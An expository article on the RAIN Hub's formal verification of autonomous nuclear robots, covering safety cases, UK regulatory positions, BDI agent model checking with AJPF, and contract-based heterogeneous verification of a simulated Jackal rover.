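# Formal verification of autonomous nuclear robots at the RAIN Hub

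## The RAIN Hub and the evidence a nuclear robot needs

The Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN) Hub was a publicly funded British research consortium, led by the University of Manchester, that developed robots for nuclear sites. Much of its work concerned robots that can enter areas too radioactive for people. One group, which included Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Luckcuck and Marie Farrell, studied how to show in advance that an autonomous robot's software will choose safe actions. Their main tool was formal verification, which means checking mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precise specification.

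The hub started in September 2017 with £12 million from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, according to Lennox (2021). It brought together nine universities and RACE, the robotics centre of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), and had more than 30 full-time researchers. It was one of a set of Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council hubs for robotics in hazardous environments, under grant EP/R026084. A further £2.5 million in April 2021 extended the programme by twelve months. In September 2022, Lennox (2022) described the hub in the past tense and presented RAICo as its successor. Sellafield, UKAEA and the University of Manchester set up RAICo's first centre in Whitehaven, Cumbria.

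The verification team began at the University of Liverpool. Fisher led the hub's safety-case working group from there, according to the RAIN Hub's second-year report. By June 2021, Fisher and Dennis were at Manchester, and Luckcuck had moved to Maynooth University in Ireland after posts at both Liverpool and Manchester.

### Robots with drivers

The hub's Lyra robot, a small tracked vehicle, surveyed a 140-metre ventilation duct under the laboratories at Dounreay, a former reactor research site in the far north of Scotland. It carried five radiation detectors, two cameras, a laser scanner and an arm for taking samples. A person controlled the vehicle and the arm remotely. In case the robot failed, the engineers provided a winch to haul it out and an independent wireless device to restart it. According to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester robots cleaning up the world's trickiest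 nuclear sites* (2022), Lyra still needed a human operator, as did AVEXIS, a submersible intended for the flooded reactor at Fukushima. The hub did have software that let robots explore and survey by themselves.

The verification team, by contrast, demonstrated its verified decision-making mainly in simulation. In its main nuclear example, a simulated Jackal (a small wheeled rover) measures radiation in a waste store.

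It is hard to establish whether a robot with formally verified decisions has since worked on an active site. Lennox listed deployments at the JET fusion reactor and around Chernobyl, but under verification listed a white paper. *Regulatory sandboxing*, an April 2026 report by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), noted only limited examples of AI in operational use in nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety functions. This suggests that verified robots are not routine, though it doesn't rule out one being in use somewhere.

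### The safety case

Before using new equipment, a site operator must write a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the equipment is safe enough for a stated use. ONR's inspectors assess it. A safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the claim might be that a robot will not hit a wall hard enough to damage it, the argument might be that a switch cuts the motors on contact, and the evidence might be a record of tests on the switch.

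UK law in this field mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. The central goal is that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so an operator must take every measure that is reasonable for the risk. The law neither forbids autonomy nor requires a mathematical proof. A developer who wants to use a proof as evidence must show which claim it supports.

In practice, operators relied little on claims about software. The hub held two full-day workshops with ONR. The first covered how ONR assesses robots and how to present evidence about autonomous ones. The second took place in Manchester on 12 April 2019, with six participants from ONR. *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics* (Luckcuck, 2019) reported the discussion. Four nuclear organisations each brought a case: a pair of remotely operated arms for work inside JET, two laser cutters and a robotic arm in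 a sealed glovebox. The protections in these cases were largely physical. Sellafield's laser cutter, for instance, had a "fuse curtain" that removed power if the beam left the safe cutting area.

Luckcuck found that most operators made no safety claim for software and assumed it would fail. People also believed that operators did not want autonomy and that ONR would not readily permit it, and development had stalled until very recently. The operators' caution has a sound basis, since a curtain that cuts the power works whatever the software does. But the curtain can't help a robot choose a good route, and the more decisions a robot makes, the more an operator will want to rely on some of them.

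### Why testing was not enough

In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed research on formal methods for robots. They judged that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that an autonomous robot behaves correctly or to support its certification, because such robots combine complex decision-making software with uses in which failure can hurt people. Tests cover only a sample of a robot's behaviour, and a robot that reacts to what it finds can meet more situations than anyone can stage. Physical trials of an unfinished robot are also slow and sometimes dangerous.

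Some evidence also supports simulation. Luckcuck and Fisher, in a later paper with ONR staff, cited a 2017 study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. However, reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one. According to *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (2021), large computers can run billions of randomly varied scenarios and still not cover every case.

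*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the system does what its users need. For example, verification might show that a rover always stops within half a metre, while validation might show that half a metre is too far in a crowded store. Formal verification starts from a requirement, such as "the rover never enters a zone above the dose limit", written in a logical language.

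*Model checking* can establish such a requirement by automatically searching every reachable state of a program or model for a violation. For a rover that must visit several waypoints, the search covers every order of visits and every sensor reading that the model allows. *Theorem proving* derives the requirement logically from stated assumptions. It suits claims about an unlimited number of cases, such as the claim that a route planner never returns a path through an obstacle, whatever the map.

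Both methods usually work from a description of the world, which may be wrong. The *reality gap* is the difference between the environment modelled at design time and the one the robot encounters. For example, a fallen drum may block a corridor that is clear on the map. *Runtime verification* partly addresses this gap by using a monitor to compare the running system's behaviour with a formal specification. The monitor might raise an alarm when the rover exceeds its speed limit.

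How much of this applies depends on how the robot makes its decisions. In *symbolic AI*, people write the rules, for example "if the battery is low, return to the door". In *learned AI*, the behaviour comes from training on data, such as thousands of labelled photographs of waste drums for an image classifier. A model checker can work through written rules, but a classifier is harder to specify because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a drum. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, identifies this lack of specification and opaque decision-making as a main obstacle to analysing hazards.

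A single robot often contains both learned and rule-based components. Many research robots run on the *Robot Operating System* (ROS), middleware in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. A camera node may send images to a learned classifier, which sends labels to a rule-based planner.

### The white paper with ONR

The workshops led to a joint document, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021), which sets out principles for robots in hazardous environments. Three of its six authors were ONR staff. According to the RAIN Hub's third-year report, the document was written because developers did not yet have a standard for building and assuring systems with any degree of autonomy.

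The central design advice is that developers should choose a method of autonomy as they would choose a programming language for a safety-critical system, with ease of verification among the main criteria. This favours using rule-based agents, which are programs that select among explicit actions according to what they perceive, to decide what the robot should do. Developers should use opaque learned techniques only where necessary, and should avoid systems that keep learning after deployment unless they have no alternative.

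When a robot needs a learned component, Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues recommend adding a "governor", a simpler component that engineers can analyse and that checks the learned component's output before it affects the rest of the robot. An image classifier, for instance, should never drive the motors directly. The developer should also measure how badly the classifier can err and whether small changes in its input alter its output.

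Under the other recommendations, developers should identify the components that matter most to safety and apply the strongest methods to them, so that they can formally verify the robot's main decisions without having to verify the whole machine this way. They should use formal methods, simulation and physical tests to corroborate one another. Because of the reality gap, they should complement checks before deployment with monitors during operation. They should define each task precisely, including how it can fail, and trace every requirement from the design to the finished system. They should assess hardware as well as software, and consider both physical hazards and ethical ones such as covert surveillance of workers. A robot that replaces a remote-controlled one should keep remote control as a backup.

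Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) argue in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for low-level decisions such as classifying an image. They say it is possible for high-level choices about behaviour, and they think developers should treat it as essential there.

These are recommendations to developers. Luckcuck (2022), in *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments*, described the white paper as a basis for further consultation and discussion. The hub listed step-by-step guides and case studies among its next steps, to make the principles concrete.

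### A safety case for a pond robot

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, applied the principles to a hypothetical robot because no suitable deployment was available. The robot, loosely based on an existing surface vehicle, surveys a spent nuclear fuel pond more than ten metres deep. They built an outline safety case for one hazard, a collision with the pond's structure or contents. From experience of such places, they estimated that a collision would cause a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts, and they argued that the same strategies would work for doses up to 20 millisieverts.

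They worked out two protections. The simpler is a ring of feelers around the hull. Contact trips a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. An engineer can calculate how reliable the device is because it has so few parts. But it can only stop the robot, and if it operates too often, its parts wear out and the staff may be tempted to disable it.

The more ambitious protection lets the robot avoid obstacles. A learned image classifier helps it navigate, but Anderson and Dennis considered it infeasible to base any safety claim on such a component. They added an independent ultrasonic or laser sensor, built by conventional methods. Either the classifier or the sensor can trigger avoidance alone, so the robot can still respond to an obstacle that the classifier misses. A separate rule-based program then chooses the manoeuvre, and a model checker can examine its rules.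 If the manoeuvre takes too long, a timer can trigger a complete stop.

Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain" that an operator could already use the whiskers. They thought the verified reasoning would have to wait for more suitable languages and tools, although the method already existed. MCAPL, the framework they had in mind, was academic software that relied on the Java programming language, and they knew of no model checker for program code that could express time limits.

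They concluded that autonomy in itself need not bar a robot from a nuclear site, because the usual ways of analysing hazards still apply. That seems right, but the example gives formal verification a smaller role than one might expect. The protection that is ready today needs no verified reasoning. Proofs about the robot's decisions start to matter when stopping the robot is not enough and the operator wants the safety case to rely on the robot's own judgement. The example is also only an outline. ONR and Sellafield commented on it, but parts are placeholders for documents that only a real project would produce.

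### ONR's position in 2025 and 2026

Fisher and Dennis continued their discussions with regulators, helping to organise a Manchester workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies in September 2024. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes the workshop. ONR's general position is that AI falls under the same principles as any other technology, and it names autonomous surveying during clean-up among the possible benefits.

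Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR and industry worked through two AI applications, one for reading X-ray images of welds and the other for sorting nuclear waste. ONR (2026) concluded that the UK's outcome-focused framework suits AI, and that the safety of any application depends on its design and implementation, but these findings are not a formal regulatory position. Both applications used image-analysis systems that do not learn in operation, so the findings have little direct bearing on a robot that decides where to go.

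ONR's summary of the research it commissioned is more cautious, saying that researchers have so far found no suitable way to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. ONR added that it now sees signs that the right architecture may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some applications, which is close to the reasoning behind the governor. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) places the nuclear industry early in the first phase of that work. It recommends trying out assurance techniques on systems with at most "limited control" before moving to full autonomy.

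ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

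## Model checking the robot's decisions

The group developed its method for verifying a robot's choices before the RAIN Hub existed. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018, first released in 2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argued that the most important thing to establish about a robot's decision-making program is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They tried the method on a search-and-rescue robot, a group of satellites and a car's cruise control. The hub's team later applied it to the Jackal rover.

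### Beliefs in place of outcomes

A conventional safety requirement concerns the world. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, it looks like this:

□ ¬bad

The box means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means that nothing bad ever happens. For a rover, "bad" might stand for being in a zone above the dose limit. Dennis and colleagues replaced this formula with another:

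□ B ¬bad

Here B means "the agent believes", and a belief is an entry in the program's store of facts. The new formula means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They changed requirements about progress in the same way, from "something good eventually happens" (◇ good) to "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened" (◇ B good).

They described the new safety formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Strictly, that description fits a weaker formula, □ ¬B bad, which an agent with no information satisfies because it believes nothing. A rover with a disconnected radiation detector could drive through a hot zone and never believe it was in danger. The new formula requires the rover to believe it is safe, so the same rover would violate it unless its program assumed safety from the start.

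The group's property language allows only a simple statement after B, without a "not", so a developer who wants the stronger version needs a positive belief such as "safe". The cruise-control example had such a belief, and Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

### Why check beliefs?

The main reason for checking the robot's decisions rather than their outcomes is the reality gap, the difference between a model and the real world. A proof that a robot will reach its goal depends on a model of its motors, the floor and any people nearby. The assumptions in such a model can be so deep in the code that even the modellers overlook them. The agent's choices are finite, so a program can search through them all.

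Dennis and colleagues also wanted to check the software that would run on the robot. An older approach, the hybrid automaton, puts the decisions and the physics into one mathematical model. Such models scale poorly as the decisions become more complex, and are usually separate from the robot's code.

Many of these agents replace a human operator, so it also makes sense to ask whether the agent would make the same choices as the operator, given the same sensor readings. In their tutorial slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis described an agent with 36 plans that flies an unmanned aircraft. They checked, among other properties, that the agent does not turn right near an aerodrome unless it has permission, a rule that human pilots follow. They added that such checks are clearly not enough to certify an aircraft.

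One objection is that a robot's beliefs can be false, so it can still hit a drum in a corridor it believes is clear. Dennis and colleagues accepted that their guarantees cover the robot's decisions and not its effects on the world. They replied that verification should include an explicit list of assumptions about the world.

They demonstrated this with the search robot, which looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares. The model checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then assumed that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. They used a separate logic tool to derive from the model checker's result and these assumptions that the robot actually finds the person. Without the assumption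 that the person stays still, the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

This is a good reply because an operator can read and test the assumptions, but much of the safety claim then depends on them. In the cruise-control example, other researchers had already proved that a certain distance between cars prevents collisions. The agent's proof added only that it keeps that distance if something else calculates it correctly. In a waste store, the corresponding assumptions are that the radiation detector works and that the rover goes where its planner sends it. Evidence for these assumptions has to come mostly from testing.

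### How the Jackal agent runs

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, used the method on the simulated Jackal. The waste store has 13 waypoints. Waypoint 0 is the door, which doubles as the decontamination zone, and the rover should measure the radiation at each of the other 12 at least once. If the radiation is too high, it should abandon the mission and return to the door. A separate component labels each reading green, orange or red. The simulation does not include a battery, so the rover always has enough power.

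The agent that makes these decisions is written in Gwendolen, a language for *BDI agents*, which are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Desires are the agent's goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The BDI model derives from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human practical reasoning, according to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020).

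A programmer writes the agent's plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is usually a new belief or goal, the guard is a condition on what the agent currently believes, and the body is a list of steps to carry out if the guard holds. In simplified form, the Jackal's plan for a red reading is:

`+danger_red : {~B going(0)} <- +going(0), move(door);`

The plus sign means that the agent adds something to its store, and `~B` means that it does not hold the belief. So when the agent comes to believe there is red-level danger, and does not already believe it is going to waypoint 0, it records that it is going there and then sends the command to move.

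A normal mission runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with the coordinates of the waypoints, the order in which to visit them, and the goal of inspecting waypoint 1.
2. That goal triggers a plan whose guard requires that the agent has no belief in red or orange danger and is not already heading for the door. The agent records `going(1)` and sends the command to move.
3. When the navigation software reports success, the agent deletes `going(1)`, performs the inspection and adds the goal of inspecting waypoint 2.
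4. If a belief in red or orange danger arrives at any point, the agent records `going(0)` and sends the rover to the door.
5. If the navigation software reports that a move has failed, the agent prints "Failure".

The guard in step 2 is the weaker kind of safety condition, since it checks only for the absence of a danger belief and doesn't require a belief that the area is safe. In the published listing, a rover whose radiation detector had failed without warning would therefore carry on to the next waypoint.

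### How AJPF searches the program

Gwendolen agents run in MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages), the framework that Anderson and Dennis had in mind for the pond robot. MCAPL includes a model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends an existing checker for Java programs. AJPF executes the same agent code that the robot will use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the check doesn't slow the robot down, because it runs before the mission.

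Java programs run on a virtual machine, which is software that carries out their instructions. Java PathFinder has a modified virtual machine that records every point where the program could take more than one branch. After following one branch, it backtracks to an earlier choice and tries another. Meanwhile, a component called a listener compares each run with a description of the runs that would violate the property.

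Fisher and Dennis illustrated this with a program that picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and moves it one step at a time towards 2. The property to check is that the number eventually equals 2. The checker tries all four starting numbers and finds no violation, which proves the property. If one starting number led to an endless loop that never reached 2, the checker would report that loop as a counterexample.

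Many of the branches in a robot's agent come from perceptions, the pieces of information that arrive from outside. The verifiers list the perceptions the agent could receive, then replace the sensors with a random generator that supplies a new set each time the agent acts. AJPF explores every set the generator could produce, which covers successful and failed actions as well as combinations that make little sense. The cruise-control check, for instance, included a driver braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor could conceivably report.

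The search is exhaustive only for the perceptions on the list, which Dennis and colleagues chose by hand. They also treated reasoning as instantaneous, so perceptions changed only when the agent took an action. The search could therefore miss an error that depends on perceptions changing while the agent is reasoning.

Still, model checking found mistakes in the satellite agent, which the team had already tested in simulation and on hardware in a laboratory. The agent lacked plans for some rapid changes, such as a thruster reporting a new fault just after the agent had repaired it. The team added the missing plans.

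### The cost of trying everything

If there are *n* perceptions and each can be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations at every step. Ten perceptions give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. Over *k* steps there are up to 2ⁿᵏ sequences. Many sequences lead to the same program state, so there are far fewer states than sequences, but the number of states still grows enough to limit what the checker can handle.

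The satellite study gives some idea of how much computing model checking takes. Its figures are historical because they come from the 2013 software on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. The inputs that Dennis and colleagues listed for each check determine the number of combinations.

| Check | Yes/no inputs | Combinations per step | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster faults | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
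| One satellite, faults possible in one thruster | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, faults possible in three thrusters | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader of four satellites, changing formation | 4 | 16 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The rows involve different properties, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of growth. The time also depends on how much the agent reasons in each state, which is why the leader took far longer than the single satellite despite having a similar number of states. In the second row, the team proved that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, assuming repairs work. They wanted to prove this with faults in all three thrusters, but the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

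AJPF is slow partly because it checks real code. The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program running on Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine. Fisher and Dennis reported that AJPF took minutes or hours, while tools that check a simplified model, such as Spin, took seconds. The group has explored using AJPF to generate models for those faster tools.

### What the proofs about the Jackal mean

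Luckcuck and colleagues proved several properties of the Jackal agent, using waypoints 4 and 5 as representative cases. One property concerns progress through the mission. If the agent believes that it was going to waypoint 4, that the move succeeded and that there is no danger, it will eventually have the goal of inspecting waypoint 5.

Another property was meant to show that the rover inspects waypoint 4 when it gets there. It required that, under the same conditions, the agent eventually performs the action `inspect`. But the action does not specify a waypoint, and "eventually" sets no deadline. The property would therefore still hold if a faulty agent skipped the measurement at waypoint 4 and later inspected waypoint 5. The published agent does not have this fault.

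The repaired property requires the agent to believe that the particular waypoint has been inspected, instead of requiring only the inspect action, so an inspection of waypoint 5 can't count for waypoint 4. The printed formula still has only `inspect` after the belief operator, so the repair works only if the reader adds the waypoint number implied by the accompanying text. The proof also now covers what the agent recorded rather than what it did, so the program must add the record only after a successful measurement.

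Mistakes like this are easy to miss in logical notation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements. A translation of the original property, such as "the rover will inspect something at some point", might well have led a reader to question it.

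### When the move to the exit fails

The property that matters most for safety concerns radiation:

□ ((B danger_red ∨ B danger_orange) → ◇ B going(0))

The symbol ∨ means "or" and the arrow means "implies". AJPF proved that whenever the agent believes there is red or orange danger, it will eventually believe that it is going to waypoint 0, the exit. The requirement behind this property, however, was that the rover should *return* to the entry point.

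Suppose the rover gets a red reading at waypoint 7 and a fallen drum blocks the way out. The agent adds `danger_red`, which triggers the plan shown earlier. The plan's first step records `going(0)`, which satisfies the property before the rover has moved. The agent then sends the command to move, the navigation software reports failure, and the agent prints "Failure". The listing contains no plan to try again, and the danger plans can't start again because their guards require that the agent is not already going to the exit. The rover therefore stays in the radiation, even though the property holds throughout.

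The property would still hold if someone deleted the `move` command from the plan, because it only concerns a belief about where the rover is heading. AJPF's result is correct, but an operator who read it as "the rover leaves when it detects danger" would be relying on something nobody had proved.

A stronger property would be that the agent eventually believes it has *reached* the exit. No agent could guarantee this if every move might fail, so the proof would need an explicit assumption that moves to the exit succeed, like the assumptions in the satellite study. A developer could also check how the agent responds to failure, for example by requiring that it eventually calls an operator whenever a move to the exit fails. The published agent would not pass that check because it has no such plan, and the counterexample would show the developer what to add. Luckcuck and colleagues examined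 the rover's navigation separately and added monitors for use during operation, but neither gives the agent a way to recover.

### What AJPF cannot express

Some requirements for a nuclear robot cannot be expressed in AJPF's property language. The most serious gap is probably time. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a rover that leaves a hot zone after ten hours satisfies the property as well as one that leaves at once, although its electronics would receive a much larger dose. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* notes that Gwendolen has only limited support for actions that take time. AJPF's property language also lacks the "next" operator found in many temporal logics, so a developer cannot require a response in the next step.

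AJPF also cannot handle probabilities by itself. Sensors usually come with a reliability figure, and Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove statements such as "if the sensors are right 98% of the time and actions succeed 98% of the time, the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state 97% of the time". They had begun to connect AJPF to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

Properties can't contain general variables either. To prove something about every waypoint, a developer must write a separate formula for each one, which is why the published Jackal properties mention waypoints 4 and 5. An underscore can stand for any value, and the Jackal properties use it for the identification number of a move. But underscores can't link two parts of a formula, so they can't be used to state that the rover inspects the same waypoint it has just reached.

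Finally, AJPF handles decimal numbers poorly, which is awkward for a robot that works with coordinates and radiation levels. The Jackal agent avoids part of the problem because it receives a colour instead of the radiation reading. Its proofs therefore assume that the component assigning the colours does so correctly.

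## Combining several verification methods on one robot

AJPF can check the Jackal agent's decisions, but those decisions depend on other programs that estimate the rover's position, drive it and label its radiation readings. AJPF cannot check these programs because they are not agent programs. The group therefore used *heterogeneous verification*, verifying different components of one system by different methods, formal or not.

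### Four methods on a simulated Mars rover

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) applied several verification methods to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity. People on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, and messages take 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that made its own decisions could work much faster. The simulated rover has a Gwendolen agent and patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high and should not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

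Researchers checked the agent with AJPF. One property was that whenever the agent sends the rover to waypoint A, the agent eventually believes that the rover is there.

Cardoso and colleagues used Dafny to verify the interface between the agent and its surroundings. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and an automatic theorem prover checks those statements. The team modelled the agent's decisions in Dafny and proved that the modelled agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are all ready. They also proved that the modelled rover is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high.

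Pairs of ROS nodes connect the agent to the hardware. In each pair, a client passes on a command, such as "open the arm", and a server carries it out and reports the result. The team described these exchanges in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for sequences of events. They then used the FDR4 model checker to show that each command starts on the correct server and that the client eventually receives a result.

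Finally, they used ROSMonitoring, a tool that routes messages between ROS nodes through monitors. One monitor checked that the rover classified its surroundings as "fine" when the wind and radiation values were both below 5. The Dafny model contained the same rule, so the monitor tested whether the running system matched the model.

AJPF could not have done all of this, because its property language cannot describe messages between nodes outside the agent. The size of a problem can also force a change of method. Luckcuck and colleagues describe another rover study in which a model checker could not verify a route planner on grids larger than 4 × 4. The researchers switched to a proof that covered grids of any size, but had to use a more abstract version of the planner.

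The weakness of the Curiosity study is that it did not combine its verification results. For example, the agent can believe it has reached waypoint A only if the wheels' software reports back. The CSP check covers those reports, but the study had no rule for combining that check with AJPF's result to reach a conclusion about the whole rover. Cardoso and colleagues left that to future work.

### A contract for each node

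In their paper on the Jackal, first released in 2022 and revised in August 2026, Luckcuck and colleagues proposed a way to connect the results of different verification methods. They reduce the robot's software to a short list of important nodes, then write a *contract* for each one, stating what the node assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They combine the contracts to derive properties of the whole system, verify each node with whatever method suits it, and generate monitors from the contracts.

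If A is a node's assumption, G its guarantee, *i* its input and *o* its output, the contract means:

A(i) → ◇ G(o)

In words, if the node receives an input that satisfies its assumption, it eventually produces an output that satisfies its guarantee. As with the agent's properties, "eventually" sets no deadline.

The simplest rule covers two nodes in sequence. It has four conditions, which must hold for all inputs and outputs:

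1. A₁(i₁) → ◇ G₁(o₁)
2. A₂(i₂) → ◇ G₂(o₂)
3. o₁ = i₂
4. G₁(o₁) → A₂(i₂)

The conclusion is:

A₁(i₁) → ◇ G₂(o₂)

The first two conditions require that each node meets its contract. The others require that the first node's output is the second node's input, and that the first node's guarantee implies the second node's assumption. If all of these hold, a suitable input to the first node eventually leads to a correct output from the second. A longer chain needs the same check for each pair of connected nodes.

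On the Jackal, for instance, the localisation node guarantees that it outputs exactly one estimated position, and the navigation node assumes that it receives exactly one. The rule therefore applies, so the navigation node's guarantee eventually holds.

Other rules cover nodes that feed several others, nodes that take input from several others, and loops. The rule for merging inputs assumes that a node's outputs persist. Otherwise, a radiation label might disappear before the message about the rover's arrival came, and the agent would never have both at once. Users must ensure that this assumption holds and apply the rules by hand.

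### Composing the Jackal's nodes

Luckcuck and colleagues reduced the Jackal's software to four nodes. Localisation and navigation consist mainly of widely used ROS packages.

| Node | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | Outputs exactly one estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | Reports arrival exactly when the agent has sent the rover to a position and localisation places it there | 47 simulated runs |
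| Radiation sensor | The reading is zero or more | When told to inspect, records the inspection and labels the reading green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 or more) | Proof by hand |
| Agent | The label is red, orange or green | Inspects each new waypoint and moves on, but heads for the exit after a red or orange label or when no waypoints remain | AJPF |

The agent takes input from both navigation and the radiation sensor, so Luckcuck and colleagues used the rule for merging inputs. They had to show that the guarantees of those two nodes together imply the agent's assumption. The assumption is only that the label is red, orange or green, which holds by definition. They concluded that if the rover has a single estimated position and the radiation reading is valid, the agent's guarantee eventually holds.

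This conclusion guarantees little about radiation. If a faulty sensor labelled a reading of 300 "green", the agent's assumption would still hold, because green is a permitted label, and the contracts would still compose. The agent would drive on to the next waypoint while complying with its contract. Only the sensor's own proof, with its thresholds of 120 and 250, rules out this error.

A more useful result would combine the two guarantees. The sensor must label a reading of 250 or more "red", and the agent must respond to "red" by sending the rover to the exit, so a reading of 250 or more leads to a command to leave. The composition rule doesn't produce this statement because its conclusion keeps only the last node's guarantee.

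### Errors in the agent's contract

The contracts also have to match what the operator wants. The written requirements for the Jackal equate high radiation with "red", so only a red label should end the mission, but the agent's contract also sends the rover to the exit after an orange label. An orange reading of 150 at waypoint 2 would end the survey with ten waypoints unmeasured, even though the requirements call for it to continue. Leaving early is the more cautious choice for the rover, but it defeats the purpose of the inspection, so someone should decide explicitly whether an orange label ends the mission.

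The contract has a more serious logical error. Its last guarantee requires the agent to head for the exit if the label is red or orange, or if there is no waypoint numbered *i* + 1. The formula applies to every whole number *i*, without tying *i* to the rover's position. For *i* = 12, the condition is true wherever the rover is, because the store has no waypoint 13. Read literally, the formula therefore requires the agent to head for the exit at all times. Another guarantee requires it to inspect any new waypoint it reaches, and it cannot satisfy both because it issues one command at a time.

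The error did not invalidate the checks, because the researchers in effect corrected it each time they translated the contract. Their AJPF property applies the condition only when the rover has reached waypoint 12, and the published monitor omits the condition. But the composition rules could not have revealed the error, because they compare one node's guarantees with another node's assumptions and do not test whether a single node's guarantees are compatible with each other.

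### The evidence for each node

Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the links between the contracts and the checks on individual nodes are not formal. A person reads the contract and decides what to prove or test. The researchers chose informal links because formal ones are often difficult or impossible to make, and because informal links allow ordinary testing, which is likely to be the main option for a neural network. However, the evidence may support a somewhat different claim from the one in the contract.

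For localisation, they reviewed the code and found that the node's message format can hold only one position at a time. They decided against an experiment because the simulated sensors have no noise, so a stationary rover would always get the same estimate. The review supports the contract, but the contract requires only a single position, so a rover that wrongly placed itself at the exit would still satisfy it.

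To test navigation, they sent the simulated rover to random places in the store and measured how far from the goal it stopped. Over 47 runs, the distance averaged 21.4 cm and ranged from 8 to 43 cm. They had configured the navigation software to accept an error of up to 25 cm along each of two axes, and concluded that the node met its contract.

The worst run contradicts that conclusion if the tolerance applies to the rover's real position. A tolerance of 25 cm on each axis allows the rover to be at most about 35 cm from the goal, but it was 43 cm away, possibly because the navigation software stops when the *estimated* position is close enough and the estimate was wrong. No contract limits the error in the estimated position.

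The published standard deviation of 4 mm must also be a mistake. The 47 runs had a mean of 21.4 cm and extremes of 8 and 43 cm, so the standard deviation must be at least about 3.7 cm, even if all the other runs were almost identical. The intended figure may have been 4 cm. Luckcuck and colleagues used the small spread to argue that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm from its goal, so the error matters when deciding how much clearance to leave around a waste drum.

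For the radiation sensor, they modelled the node as a short program with two comparisons and proved its properties by hand in *Hoare logic*. This method starts from a condition that holds before a program runs and works through each instruction to show what holds afterwards. For example, if the reading is below 120, the program must take the first branch and output "green". The printed proof for green uses the contract's threshold, but the proofs for orange and red use 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250. This slip is easy to fix because the same reasoning works for any two thresholds in increasing order. The proofs cover a model of the node, so someone must still check that the real code matches it.

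The agent's evidence came from AJPF, but Luckcuck and colleagues also wrote a second agent in Dafny to show that a developer can replace one implementation with another that obeys the same contract. Dafny proved the new agent's stated conditions automatically, but one of them is weaker than the contract. The contract requires a move to the next waypoint after a safe inspection, while the Dafny condition only requires the agent's list of commands to include a move to some waypoint. An agent that went from waypoint 4 to waypoint 6 could satisfy the Dafny condition. A formal link between the contract and the Dafny conditions would have exposed the difference.

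### Monitors as a safety net

Because these links are informal, Luckcuck and colleagues also check the contracts while the robot runs. They write the contracts in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), specifying each node's assumptions and guarantees and the ROS channels that carry its inputs and outputs. A prototype tool, VANDA, translates the guarantees into monitors, which ROSMonitoring runs as extra nodes. When a monitor detects a violation, it publishes an error message that the rest of the system can respond to.

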